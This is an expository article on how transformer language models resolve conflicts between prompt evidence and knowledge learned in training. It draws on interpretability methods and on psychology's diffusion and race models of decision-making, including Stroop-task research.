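# How Transformers Settle Conflicts Between the Prompt and What They Learned in Training: Timing and Depth

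## Learned answers, prompt evidence and the layers of a transformer

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it can draw on two sources. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, hold a great deal of factual knowledge, and its prompt holds whatever the user, the operator or a search tool has supplied. Usually the two sources agree, or only one of them bears on the question. Researchers call a disagreement between them a context-memory conflict. Which source prevails varies between models, facts and even phrasings of the same question.

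One prompt in *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) includes a note that Egypt has just renamed its capital from Cairo to Beirut, then asks for the capital of Egypt. The researchers built 741 pairs of questions like this one. They put each item as two yes/no questions (is the capital named Beirut? is it named Cairo?) and gave credit only when the model got both right, because a model that always answered yes would otherwise get half the marks.

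Cairo is the learned answer here, the one the model gives from its weights when the prompt contains no relevant information. Beirut is the context answer, the one the note supports. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by first running the model on the question alone and recording its output. It then adds a context that contradicts that output, runs the model again, and classifies the new response as learned, context or other. Neither label implies that the answer is true, so if a model has the wrong capital for a country in its weights, that capital is still its learned answer.

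A conflict item is a question for which the prompt's answer differs from the one the model learned in training, so it only works if the model has learned an answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked this on 31 models. The smaller models almost never gave the learned answer to questions about who wrote a book. Several of them could not name a single author even when asked the same questions without conflicting text, so their results don't show that they favored the prompt over a learned answer. Questions about capitals are more reliable, since models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85 percent of them.

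### Why either answer can be right

The obvious reason for a model to follow its prompt over what it learned in training is that facts change after training ends. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's men, who were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final needs to take the new result from its prompt. Programmers face the same problem when a library removes a function that a model learned to use.

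The reason to answer Cairo is that prompts also contain mistakes and lies. A search tool may have fetched a false document, or an outsider may have planted the note to make the model do something its user never asked for (prompt injection). The note about Egypt can read the same in all of these situations. A model that always favored the prompt would therefore be wrong about the planted note, but it would get the football example wrong if it always favored its weights.

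*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) lists when context should overwrite learned knowledge as one of the field's open questions. Models' current behaviour seems rather backwards, because in tests by Augenstein's group, contradictory text changed models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly.

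### What a transformer does with the prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. ("Colosseum" takes four of them in one Llama model, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for looking inside models.) Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

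$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are what the layer's attention and MLP add to it. The running total at a position is called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer's output cancels it.

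Attention copies information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there to the stream at the current position. It cannot read later positions. In the Egypt item's note, "Egypt" comes before "Beirut", so no layer can bring the new name into the state at that "Egypt". The first "Egypt" whose state can include the new name is the one in the question.

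The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately, and much factual recall seems to happen there. The standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked parts of the computation in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual queries per model that the model completed correctly. Early MLP layers add associated facts to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation (what instrument someone played, say) moves to the final position, where the answer forms. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching fact from the subject's state. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention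 to the other words cut the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the effect at earlier layers. If the Egypt example works the same way, early MLPs add associations such as Cairo and the Nile at the "Egypt" position, and a later head retrieves Cairo.

It is roughly right that the MLPs hold a transformer's facts, but the details depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) found that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the MLP neurons it studied without changing a model's predictions much. She suspects that attention weights hold more of the knowledge than people had assumed.

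All positions go up through the layers in parallel. At layer 10, every position reads what the others held after layer 9, and nothing travels back down within a run. As Lepori and colleagues point out, an early layer simply has no access to what a later layer will work out. Imagine a model with 30 layers in which the question's "Egypt" takes in the renaming at layer 18, while the final position fetches the capital from it at layer 14. It fetches Cairo. The final position could look again at layer 20, since the architecture doesn't forbid it, but that helps only if the heads up there still do that kind of fetching. (Lepori and colleagues describe such failures as a race between steps of contextualization.)

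After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again from the first layer, repeating this for each further token. The last layer's result can therefore reach the first layer only in the next run, as a token in the text.

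### Reading a state and changing it

To find out when each answer emerges, researchers examine the states between the first and last layers, mainly with four methods. They use the logit lens and probes to read a state. With activation patching and ablation, they change part of the model's computation and record the effect on the output.

The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to the vector after an earlier layer, such as layer 12, to show which answer the model would give if the computation stopped there. It cannot show whether later layers use the information it reveals, and it can miss information they do use. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to track the gap between the log-probabilities of the context answer and the learned answer at each layer. In every model family they tested, the two log-probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

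The late separation in the capital-city tests may partly reflect when the logit lens starts to work rather than when the model decides, because intermediate layers need not store information in the format that the final step expects. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, a 2025 paper on how predictions develop across layers, treats the lens's top guesses in early layers as hard to trust for this reason. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) measures the delay in a small model. The raw logit lens revealed the computation that turns "best" into "worst" only at layers 9 to 11, while a lens with a learned correction for each layer showed it starting six layers earlier.

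A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal states. It can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Bae and colleagues trained probes to tell from a single layer whether a response followed the learned answer or the one in the context, and the probes were more accurate at deeper layers. Probes trained on factual questions mostly scored around 50 percent, or chance, on programming tasks, though accuracy peaked at about 81 percent in the largest model tested. Much of what these probes learned was evidently specific to the kind of question.

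Activation patching copies a state from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues run a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a second prompt about the Colosseum, then repeat the second run with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the output changes from Rome to Paris, that vector was sufficient to produce Paris in that setting, but patching cannot show that the unpatched model relies on that vector alone.

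Ablation removes something, for instance by setting an MLP's output to zero or by blocking attention between two positions. If the answer changes, either the removed part mattered to it or the removal damaged something else. If the answer stays the same, the part may still have been in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the model may hold the information twice or reach it by another route. Ablation suits questions of timing well because the experimenter can choose which layers to ablate. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) blocks the subject's tokens from reading the context from the first layer up to a cutoff, and varies the cutoff.

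A signal can be easy to read from a model's internal state even when editing it barely changes the model's answers. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models a false claim framed either with authority (the grass is "definitely" purple) or as an unverified rumor. On questions about countries and states, the framing shifted the share of answers that followed the context by 45 to 49 percentage points. They then looked for a direction in the residual stream that tracks authority, learning it on one of these two subjects and testing it on the other. The direction separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.995 out of 1. Editing the state along this direction at any single layer moved the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points.

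The direction seems to affect the model's behavior, although the readout alone would have made it look like a switch for authority, and the single-layer edits alone might have suggested that it does nothing. On a separate set of questions about colors, Shih and colleagues learned the direction from color prompts and swapped the values along it between authoritative and rumor prompts at eight layers in turn. This shrank the difference in behavior between the two kinds of prompt by 30 to 68 percent, depending on the model. The direction's influence seems to be spread over many layers, so an edit at one of them can easily miss it.

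### Strength, timing or both

On a pure strength account, the model gives whichever answer has stronger support, from the prompt or from training, regardless of when that support arrives. Plenty of evidence fits this account. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models rely more on learned answers, that in 17 of 31 cases models were more likely to keep the learned capital when the country was frequently mentioned, and that rewording the question alone could change the rate of learned answers by as much as 95 percentage points. On a timing account, the effect of the same support depends on the layer, or the written token, at which it arrives.

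The order of contributions can matter only because each layer computes what it adds from the current state. The final vector is a sum, so if the note contributed a fixed amount toward Beirut and the weights a fixed amount toward Cairo, only the strength of each contribution would matter, not the layer where it was added. But a state that already leans toward Cairo at layer 14 may change what information layers 15 to 30 retrieve. Whether this effect is large enough to change answers is an empirical question.

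The learned answer has strength $s_L$ and begins to affect the final position at layer $t_L$. The context has strength $s_C$ and begins to affect it at layer $t_C$. If strength alone decides which source wins, shifting $t_L$ or $t_C$ while holding both strengths fixed never changes the winner. If order alone decides, changing the strengths without changing the order never does. If both matter, the strength the context needs to win depends on when it begins to affect the final position. Order alone seems unlikely to decide, because wording changes the outcome so much, although wording could act by changing the timing. The main open question is whether strength alone decides or both matter.

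It is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of strength, because most ways of delaying a source also weaken it. Blocking the context for the first ten layers delays its influence but also leaves the model ten fewer layers in which to read it. The strength of the learned answer, $s_L$, also varies with the prompt, so measuring it once with an empty prompt is not enough. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that in over 60 percent of cases, models dropped an answer they had given correctly once some context preceded the question, whether or not the context was relevant. A passage on medieval poetry doesn't suggest another director for *The Dark Knight*, but it can still make a model drop the learned answer. A fair test therefore has to measure both strengths with comparable text in place, and then vary the timing separately.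 Psychologists who study human choices have faced the same problem, and their sequential sampling models use separate parameters for the strength of an influence and the moment it starts.

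## Sequential sampling models and the Stroop task

Sequential sampling models describe a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that arrives one piece at a time. Each piece moves the total toward one answer or the other, and the decision maker answers when the total reaches a threshold. The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s wanted inspectors to be able to stop testing a batch of goods as soon as they had seen enough to judge it.

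Suppose an urn contains either 60 percent red balls and 40 percent blue ones, or the reverse. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back and draws again. After the draws $d_1, \dots, d_t$, the log-odds that the urn is mostly red (R) rather than mostly blue (B) are

$$\log\frac{P(R\mid d_1\dots d_t)}{P(B\mid d_1\dots d_t)} = \log\frac{P_0(R)}{P_0(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{P(d_i\mid R)}{P(d_i\mid B)}$$

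A red ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the mostly blue one, so each red ball adds log 1.5, about 0.41, to a running total, and each blue ball subtracts the same amount. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, you keep drawing until the total reaches a preset upper or lower limit.

A person who wants odds of 19 to 1 before answering must keep drawing until the total passes log 19, or 2.94. If both urns were equally likely at first, concluding that the urn is mostly red takes eight more red balls than blue. If the mostly red urn was initially four times as likely, the total starts at 1.39 and four more red balls than blue are enough. Concluding that the urn is mostly blue would then take eleven more blue balls than red. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer draws on average.

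Psychologists call the total a decision variable and the preset limit a boundary. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, equate the starting point with the prior odds, and the drift with the average evidence in one sample (0.08 per draw here, if the urn is mostly red). They caution that this correspondence may be hard to establish in many experiments, such as those where an observer judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a red ball provides, but not how much a glimpse of moving dots provides, so they estimate the drift in dot experiments from behavior.

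### A head start or a steady pull

If the samples become very small and very frequent, Wald's test turns into the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978:

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

Here $x$ is the decision variable, $v$ is the drift and $dW$ is random noise, scaled by $s$. The process starts at $x_0$ and ends when $x$ reaches $+a$ or $-a$. A person's response time is the time this takes plus a non-decision time, which covers seeing the stimulus and moving a finger. The probability of finishing at the upper boundary is

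$$P(\text{upper}) = \frac{1-\exp\!\left(-2v(x_0+a)/s^2\right)}{1-\exp\!\left(-4va/s^2\right)}$$

Suppose a person sees a noisy picture of a house just after a cue announced that a face was likely. The upper boundary stands for "house", the answer that the picture supports, and $s = 1$. The cue might only shift the starting point toward "face", to $x_0 = -0.5$. The picture then moves the total toward "house" with a drift of 1.

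The cue might instead bias how the person takes in every new sample. Suppose it adds a drift of 1.2 toward "face" throughout the decision, while the picture adds a drift of 1 toward "house". The person then starts at zero with a net drift of −0.2. The table gives the chance of answering "house" in each case.

| How the prior acts | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start ($v = 1$, $x_0 = -0.5$) | 64% | 95% | 99% |
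| Steady pull ($v = -0.2$, $x_0 = 0$) | 40% | 31% | 23% |

More deliberation corrects for a biased starting point but makes errors more likely when the drift points the wrong way. The starting bias stays at 0.5 however long the decision takes, so the accumulating evidence soon outweighs it, whereas the effect of a constant bias in the drift grows along with the evidence. With $x_0 = 0$ and $s = 1$, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-2va})$, so if $v$ is negative, every increase in $a$ lowers the chance of "house".

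Moving the boundary from 1 to 2 also raises the average decision time, which is the average distance travelled divided by the drift. It rises from 0.79 to 2.30 time units with the head start, and from 0.99 to 3.80 with the steady pull. Someone with the steady pull does worse and takes nearly four times as long at the higher boundary as at the lower one.

(This depends on the prior being stronger than the evidence. If the cue pulled at 0.8 rather than 1.2, the net drift would be +0.2, and raising the boundary from 1 to 2 would increase correct answers from 60 to 69 percent.)

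Sometimes a person has to answer at a deadline, whatever the total is by then. If there is no boundary and the answer depends only on the sign of $x$ at time $T$, the chance of "house" is $\Phi\big((x_0+vT)/(s\sqrt{T})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Extending the deadline from 1 to 4 raises that chance from 69 to 96 percent with the head start and lowers it from 42 to 34 percent with the steady pull. The pattern is the same as before, which is useful because a transformer's fixed number of layers looks more like a deadline than a boundary.

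The two stopping rules differ in whether the order of the evidence matters. At a deadline, $x$ is a sum, so swapping the early and late evidence does not change it. With a boundary, early evidence can end the decision before the late evidence arrives.

### Which bias people show

The share of "house" answers isn't enough to identify which kind of bias produced it. At $a = 1$, a head start of 0.5 against a drift of 1 yields 64 percent, and so does an unbiased start with a drift of 0.29. Response times are more informative. A head start mostly affects fast responses, because little evidence has come in by then, while a biased drift keeps accumulating and so affects slow responses too.

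Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, used this difference to study people's habit of repeating, or avoiding, their previous answer. In six datasets of visual and auditory judgments, the habit was present at every response speed, and only models with a biased drift reproduced it in the slow responses. People who repeated themselves more also had larger shifts in drift. Theorists had mostly attributed the habit to the starting point, on the idea that the old decision variable had not fully decayed, but shifts in the starting point did not track the habit. A model with both shifts fit best in five of the six datasets, though the starting-point shifts were small and mostly favored switching answers, even in people who tended to repeat.

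*Prior probability and feature predictability interactively bias perceptual decisions* (Dunovan, Tremel and Wheeler, 2014) describes an experiment closer to the house example. The 23 participants each judged 500 short movies in which a face or a house lay under something like television static. Before each movie, a cue gave the true odds, for example a 90 percent chance of a face. The researchers compared several diffusion models and concluded that the cues had shifted both the starting point and the drift.

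Other cue experiments found different mixtures of starting-point and drift effects. In *Oscillatory signatures of monitoring and anticipatory strategies for probabilistic vs deterministic cues*, 54 people looked for faint circles in a checkerboard, and more predictive cues moved the starting point further. *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* reports that several earlier studies found an effect on the starting point alone. Its own exploratory analysis favored a change in drift over a change in starting point, and a model with both over either one. So knowing that someone has a prior isn't enough to tell whether more deliberation will help. I expect the same is true of a language model's learned answer, which could affect the starting point, the drift or both.

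### Races between accumulators

The diffusion model tracks a single total, the difference in evidence between two answers. Race models track a separate total for each answer, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the response. Using separate totals makes it easy to model more than two answers.

The best-known race model is probably the linear ballistic accumulator, which Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote published in 2008. At the start of a trial, each total $i$ gets a random starting level $k_i$ and a random rate $d_i$. It then rises in a straight line and reaches the threshold $b$ at time $(b-k_i)/d_i$. There is no noise within a trial, so all the variation in behavior comes from differences between trials. This makes the model attractive for a transformer, where the same prompt always produces the same states.

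Because the totals rise in straight lines, the effect of a delay is easy to calculate. Suppose one total starts immediately and rises at 0.8 per second, while its rival rises at 1 per second but starts half a second late. The first total wins if the threshold is 1, at 1.25 seconds against 1.5, but loses if the threshold is 3, at 3.75 seconds against 3.5. A late start therefore works much like a head start for the other side, but the stronger source, whose total rises faster, still wins if the threshold is high enough.

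Marius Usher and James McClelland's leaky competing accumulator, from 2001, adds noise and two further ingredients. Each total leaks away at a rate $k$, and each one suppresses the others with strength $\beta$:

$$dx_i = \Big(I_i - k\,x_i - \beta\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\Big)dt + s\,dW_i$$

$I_i$ is the incoming evidence for answer $i$, and no total can fall below zero. With two answers, and as long as both totals stay above zero, the difference $y = x_1 - x_2$ changes at an average rate of

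$$(I_1 - I_2) + (\beta - k)\,y$$

If leakage and suppression are equal, the last term vanishes and $y$ behaves like an ordinary diffusion. If suppression is stronger, an early lead grows on its own, by a factor of 2.7 in one unit of time when $\beta - k = 1$. If leakage is stronger by the same amount, 37 percent of the lead is left after one unit of time, and recent evidence counts for more. In both unequal cases, the order of the evidence can change the answer even at a deadline with no boundary, which cannot happen in the plain diffusion model.

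### Speed against strength in the Stroop task

In a conflict task, a person sees two sources of information and must respond to only one. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a color word, so the correct response to GREEN in red ink is "red". In the flanker task, they classify a central letter and ignore the letters on either side. In the Simon task, they press a left or right key depending on which letter they see, and ignore which side of the screen it appears on. A trial is congruent if the irrelevant information suggests the correct response, and incongruent if it suggests a wrong one.

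In the Stroop task, a conflicting word slows color naming, but the ink color hardly affects word reading. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, give typical times of 350 to 450 milliseconds for reading a color word and 550 to 650 milliseconds for naming a color. A conflicting word adds about 100 milliseconds to color naming, while a matching word shortens it by only 20 to 50 milliseconds.

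The 200-millisecond gap suggests a simple explanation, known as the horse race. In this account, the word reaches the response stage first and interferes with color naming, while the color arrives too late to interfere with reading. If arrival order alone explains this asymmetry, a color that appears early enough should interfere with reading.

Glaser and Glaser (1982), in *Time course analysis of the Stroop phenomenon*, separated the word and the color in time in five experiments that used naming and reading tasks. In the reading data that Cohen and colleagues reproduce, the color had no effect even when it came 400 milliseconds before the word. Roelofs (2005), in *The visual-auditory color-word Stroop asymmetry and its time course*, found a similar asymmetry with speech. Spoken color words affected the naming of color patches, but patches did not affect the naming of spoken words at any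 interval.

These experiments rule out arrival order as a complete explanation, but timing still matters. In the Glasers' data, a word that appeared more than 200 milliseconds before the color interfered very little with naming the color. The Glasers first attributed this to the participants' strategy, and later suggested that people get used to a word that has been on the screen for a while.

Cohen and colleagues proposed that the strength of a pathway explains both how fast it is and how much it interferes. They built a small neural network with one pathway for colors and one for words, both leading to the same response units. They trained it on words ten times as often as on colors, so its word connections grew stronger. Activation builds up faster through stronger connections, so the network is faster at word reading than at color naming. Noisy accumulators, much like those in the diffusion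 model, turn the activation into a response.

Attention in this network makes one pathway more responsive. Each intermediate unit has a bias of about −4, which leaves it nearly inactive, and an instruction such as "name the color" cancels the bias in the color pathway. A strong signal can still produce some activation in the unattended pathway. With the trained connection strengths, an unattended word produces an input of 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which the unit's S-shaped response function converts to an activation of 0.20. An unattended color produces an input of 2.20 − 4 = −1.80 and an activation of 0.14, which then passes to the response units through weaker connections than the word's.

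This is why giving the color a head start has so little effect. Its activation levels off at a low value, and more time cannot raise it further. In the previous section's terms, an earlier $t_C$ would not make up for an $s_C$ that is too small.

The best evidence that relative strength matters comes from a training experiment by Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar, which Cohen and colleagues also simulated. People learned to call four arbitrary shapes by color names. After one day, with 72 trials per shape, ink color interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming the color. After 20 days and 2,520 trials per shape, the shapes interfered strongly with color naming, and the colors had much less effect on shape naming. The participants had been naming colors all their lives, so the training mainly strengthened the competing response, shape naming.

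The network reproduces this reversal, but its timing is less convincing, so strength explains which process interferes with the other better than it explains when the interference occurs. The network shows a small effect on reading when the color comes well before the word. The Glasers did not find this effect, although Cohen and colleagues cite other data that contain one. The network also produces more interference when the word comes early, whereas people show less.

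### Adding a brief pulse to the drift

The size of the interference effect also varies with response speed, which a delta plot shows. To make one, researchers sort the correct responses in each condition from fastest to slowest, subtract the congruent time from the incongruent time at each percentile, and plot the difference against the average of the two times. In flanker and Stroop tasks the plot usually slopes upward, meaning interference is larger among slow responses. In the standard visual Simon task it slopes downward, and the effect can reverse among the slowest responses. Errors on incongruent trials also tend to be fast. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* explains that a diffusion model with a constant drift has trouble accounting for these patterns.

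Ulrich, Schröter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic and controlled stimulus processing in conflict tasks*, dealt with them by adding a second process. A controlled process accumulates evidence about the target at a steady rate $\mu_c$. An automatic process, which the distractor sets off, rises quickly and fades back to zero. In the most common version of this diffusion model for conflict tasks, the decision variable is

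$$x(t) = \mu_c\,t \;\pm\; A\,\frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{\,1-t/\tau} + s\,W(t)$$

with a plus sign on congruent trials and a minus sign on incongruent ones. The pulse reaches its maximum, $A$, at time $\tau$.

*Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a review by Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), illustrates the model with $\mu_c = 5$ per second, $A = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.07$ seconds and boundaries at ±0.5. On an incongruent trial with these values, the pulse first pushes toward the wrong response at 5.8 per second, slightly faster than the target pushes toward the right one. Decisions that end in this period are more likely to be wrong, which is why the model produces fast errors. At 70 milliseconds the expected total is 0.20, compared with 0.50 on a congruent trial. By 300 milliseconds only 0.02 of the pulse is left. Waiting therefore removes this bias almost completely, whereas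 a head start remains and is only outweighed by later evidence.

The model has separate parameters for how strong the distractor is ($A$) and when it acts ($\tau$). Raising $A$ increases the average congruency effect. Raising $\tau$ has much less influence on the average but changes the slope of the delta plot from negative to positive, because a late pulse comes too late to affect fast decisions but still affects slow ones. In fits to data, the pulse peaks substantially earlier in the Simon task than in the flanker task. This is plausible because a letter on the left corresponds directly to a left key press, while a flanking letter usually has to be translated into a response first.

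Besides the pulse, the model usually needs starting points that vary at random from trial to trial. Without them it tends to fit worse, largely because it predicts too few fast errors. The model also predicts that in tasks with a late pulse, a weaker target signal should increase the congruency effect, because the decision takes longer and the pulse has more time to act. This prediction is doubtful. Janczyk and colleagues cite an experiment that varied the color saturation of the targets in flanker and Simon tasks. Response times changed by about 50 milliseconds, but the congruency effect stayed roughly the same. The model can match this result if $\tau$ changes along with $\mu_c$, but then it is less clear that the two parameters describe separate processes.

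### Can a decision maker take evidence back?

On an incongruent trial, the pulse pushes toward the wrong response until time $\tau$. It then shrinks, so its contribution to the drift points toward the correct response, even though the distractor on the screen hasn't changed. Lee and Sewell (2023), in *A revised diffusion model for conflict tasks*, object that inhibition can stop a distractor from adding more evidence, but they doubt it can remove evidence already accumulated.

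Lee and Sewell think leakage, the gradual loss of accumulated evidence, is an unlikely alternative to inhibition. The leak would have to be very fast and drain the distractor's evidence while mostly sparing the target's. Studies of leakage in simple decisions have had mixed results, and one that found some support put it on a scale of 200 to 250 milliseconds, much slower than the early pulses that produce downward delta plots.

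Their revised model keeps all the accumulated evidence and instead shifts attention from the distractor to the target. The distractor has weight $w_a(t) = A_0e^{-kt}$, the target has the remaining weight $1 - w_a(t)$, and the drift is the weighted sum of their contributions. The accumulated evidence from the distractor levels off, while the evidence from the target keeps growing.

It is not obvious how this can produce a downward delta plot. Lee and Sewell's answer is that attention leaves the distractor at different speeds on congruent and incongruent trials. With target evidence of 0.6, distractor evidence of 0.4, $A_0 = 0.8$, and shift rates of 10 per second on congruent trials and 30 on incongruent ones, the drifts are

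$$v_{\text{con}}(t) = 0.6 - 0.16\,e^{-10t}, \qquad v_{\text{inc}}(t) = 0.6 - 0.8\,e^{-30t}$$

The incongruent drift starts at −0.2, toward the wrong response, but overtakes the congruent drift after about 80 milliseconds. The gap between the two evidence totals then shrinks by about a third from its peak, because attention on congruent trials stays longer on the distractor, the weaker of two sources that agree. Neither total loses any evidence as the gap shrinks.

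Janczyk, Mackenzie and Koob (2024), in *A comment on the Revised Diffusion Model for Conflict tasks (RDMC)*, defend the original model. They argue that Lee and Sewell treat the drift as the quality of the evidence in the stimulus, whereas in the original model it is only the rate at which activation changes. In their view, activation that falls toward zero is therefore not evidence for the other response. They also cite research on task switching, visual search and memory in which inhibition appears to reduce existing activation, and a model by López and Pomi in which the controlled process inhibits the automatic one, producing a pulse whose shape does not have to be assumed.

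Their main objection to the revised model is that attention has to shift at a rate that depends on whether the trial is congruent, before the decision process has identified the target. Lee and Sewell suggest that people quickly detect whether the parts of the display match. That works for distinguishing HHH from HSH, but if H and X both call for the left key, HXH is congruent even though its letters differ. The problem is worse in the Simon task, because a person needs some idea of the correct response before they can tell whether the letter's position agrees with it.

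Fit does not settle the dispute, because the better-fitting model depends on the criterion used. Janczyk and colleagues fitted both models to Simon and flanker data from the same 16 people, but left random starting points out of the original model, which put it at a disadvantage. The revised model did better for 14 people in the Simon task and 9 in the flanker task by the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters mildly. The original did better for 10 and 9 people, respectively, by the Bayesian criterion, which penalizes them more heavily.

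The revised model's timing parameters are also hard to estimate. Janczyk and colleagues simulated data with known parameters and tried to recover them from 200 trials per condition. The true and estimated shift rates correlated at only 0.22 for congruent trials and 0.35 for incongruent ones, compared with 0.72 for the original model's $\tau$. Lee and Sewell had reported far better recovery, but they started each search close to the true values.

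*Conflict Processing Is Unaffected by Stimulus Duration Across Multiple Visual Tasks* reports three experiments whose delta plots mostly fit distractor activation that fades on its own rather than persisting. This supports the idea that the distractor's effect is short-lived, but it doesn't clearly show whether the evidence already accumulated from the distractor is removed or new evidence just stops being added. Either could happen in a transformer's residual stream.

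## What counts as time, evidence and a threshold in a transformer

A diffusion model of decision-making needs a clock, a running total of evidence, a source of noise and a boundary. Nobody designed transformers to have any of these, so applying the model to a transformer first requires deciding what corresponds to each. There is a decent candidate for the running total, but none for the boundary within a single forward pass.

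### Layers, tokens and training steps

Within one forward pass, time can only mean depth, and reading research gives this interpretation some support. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) compared word predictions from different layers with measures of human reading. Earlier layers best matched gaze durations and self-paced reading times, while later layers best matched slower signals such as the N400, a brain response to unexpected words. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) measured the depth at which the prediction of each word settles. This depth helped predict reading times in eight collections of text, beyond what the word's predictability explained, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the layers.

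So the order of the layers has something to do with processing time in people, but that doesn't make a layer a unit of time. Someone who watches moving dots for twice as long gets more of the same evidence. A transformer's layer 20 has different weights from its layer 10 and may do entirely different work. (Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, comes closer to having a clock. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) uses a step size that the model computes internally and that can stand for processing time.)

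Time can also be measured in tokens read or written. Each written token comes from a new pass through the same weights, which makes tokens more uniform units than layers. But unlike a person watching evidence go by, a model reading one token at a time can attend to earlier tokens again, because they stay in the prompt. A token's position in the prompt also doesn't reliably show at which layer it affects the answer, since a note at the top may have its effect only at layer 25.

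Training steps are the third clock, and they determine strength. For example, Cohen and colleagues gave their network extra training on words, which counts as time on this clock. A fact that a model learned early in training does not necessarily emerge in an early layer.

Time in a transformer can mean layers, tokens or training, and a claim about one doesn't automatically hold for another. The claim that information about a renamed capital reaches the question too late to affect the answer is about layers. The claim that a reasoning model settles on an answer before writing it is about tokens, and the claim that frequently mentioned facts are harder for the prompt to override is about training. These kinds of time do interact, though. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) examines a response from gpt-oss-120b in which the answer "13" surfaced in earlier and earlier layers after the model had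 written it once.

### Log-odds as the running total

The best candidate for the decision variable is the log-odds between the two answers at the final position, which the logit lens can estimate at every layer. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) applied this measure to 18 language models.

Let $b_k$ be what layer $k$ adds, with $b_0$ the token's initial vector, and let $w_C$ and $w_L$ be the output vectors for the context answer and the learned answer. Most recent models, including every transformer in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), divide the stream by its overall size, $r_\ell$, before they compute scores. The log-odds after layer $\ell$ are then

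$$\Lambda_\ell = \frac{(w_C - w_L)\cdot(b_0 + b_1 + \dots + b_\ell)}{r_\ell}$$

(with the learned scaling of that step folded into the output vectors). Positive values favor the context answer.

The top of this fraction accumulates like the total in a diffusion model, but the division has no counterpart there. Suppose the top is −6 after layer 10, in favor of Cairo, and the stream's size is 2, so the log-odds are −3. The next ten layers add a lot of information about grammar and style but nothing about Cairo or Beirut, and the size grows to 6. The log-odds are now −1, so Cairo's lead has shrunk by two thirds even though no layer added evidence against it. Psychologists argue over whether people remove evidence or just stop adding it, but a transformer can weaken evidence in another way, by diluting it. The model's actual output step makes the same division, so this isn't just a quirk of the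 lens.

There is good evidence that the log-odds at the last layer behave like a decision variable. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual judgments, such as which of two patches has more contrast. If an answer depends on the sign of a noisy total, errors on easy items should be near misses. The size of the log-odds should therefore rise with easiness when the answer is right and fall when it is wrong. In the contrast task, the slopes for Qwen 2.5 7B were +8.08 for correct answers and −1.11 for errors. The same pattern appeared when the model judged from memory which of two cities has more people, even though it was right only 61.8 percent of the time. In harder visual reasoning tasks, the size of the log-odds no longer fell with easiness on errors. None of these tests put memory in conflict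 with the prompt, and they examined only the final output. They support treating the log-odds as the endpoint of a decision, but they don't show how the model reaches it.

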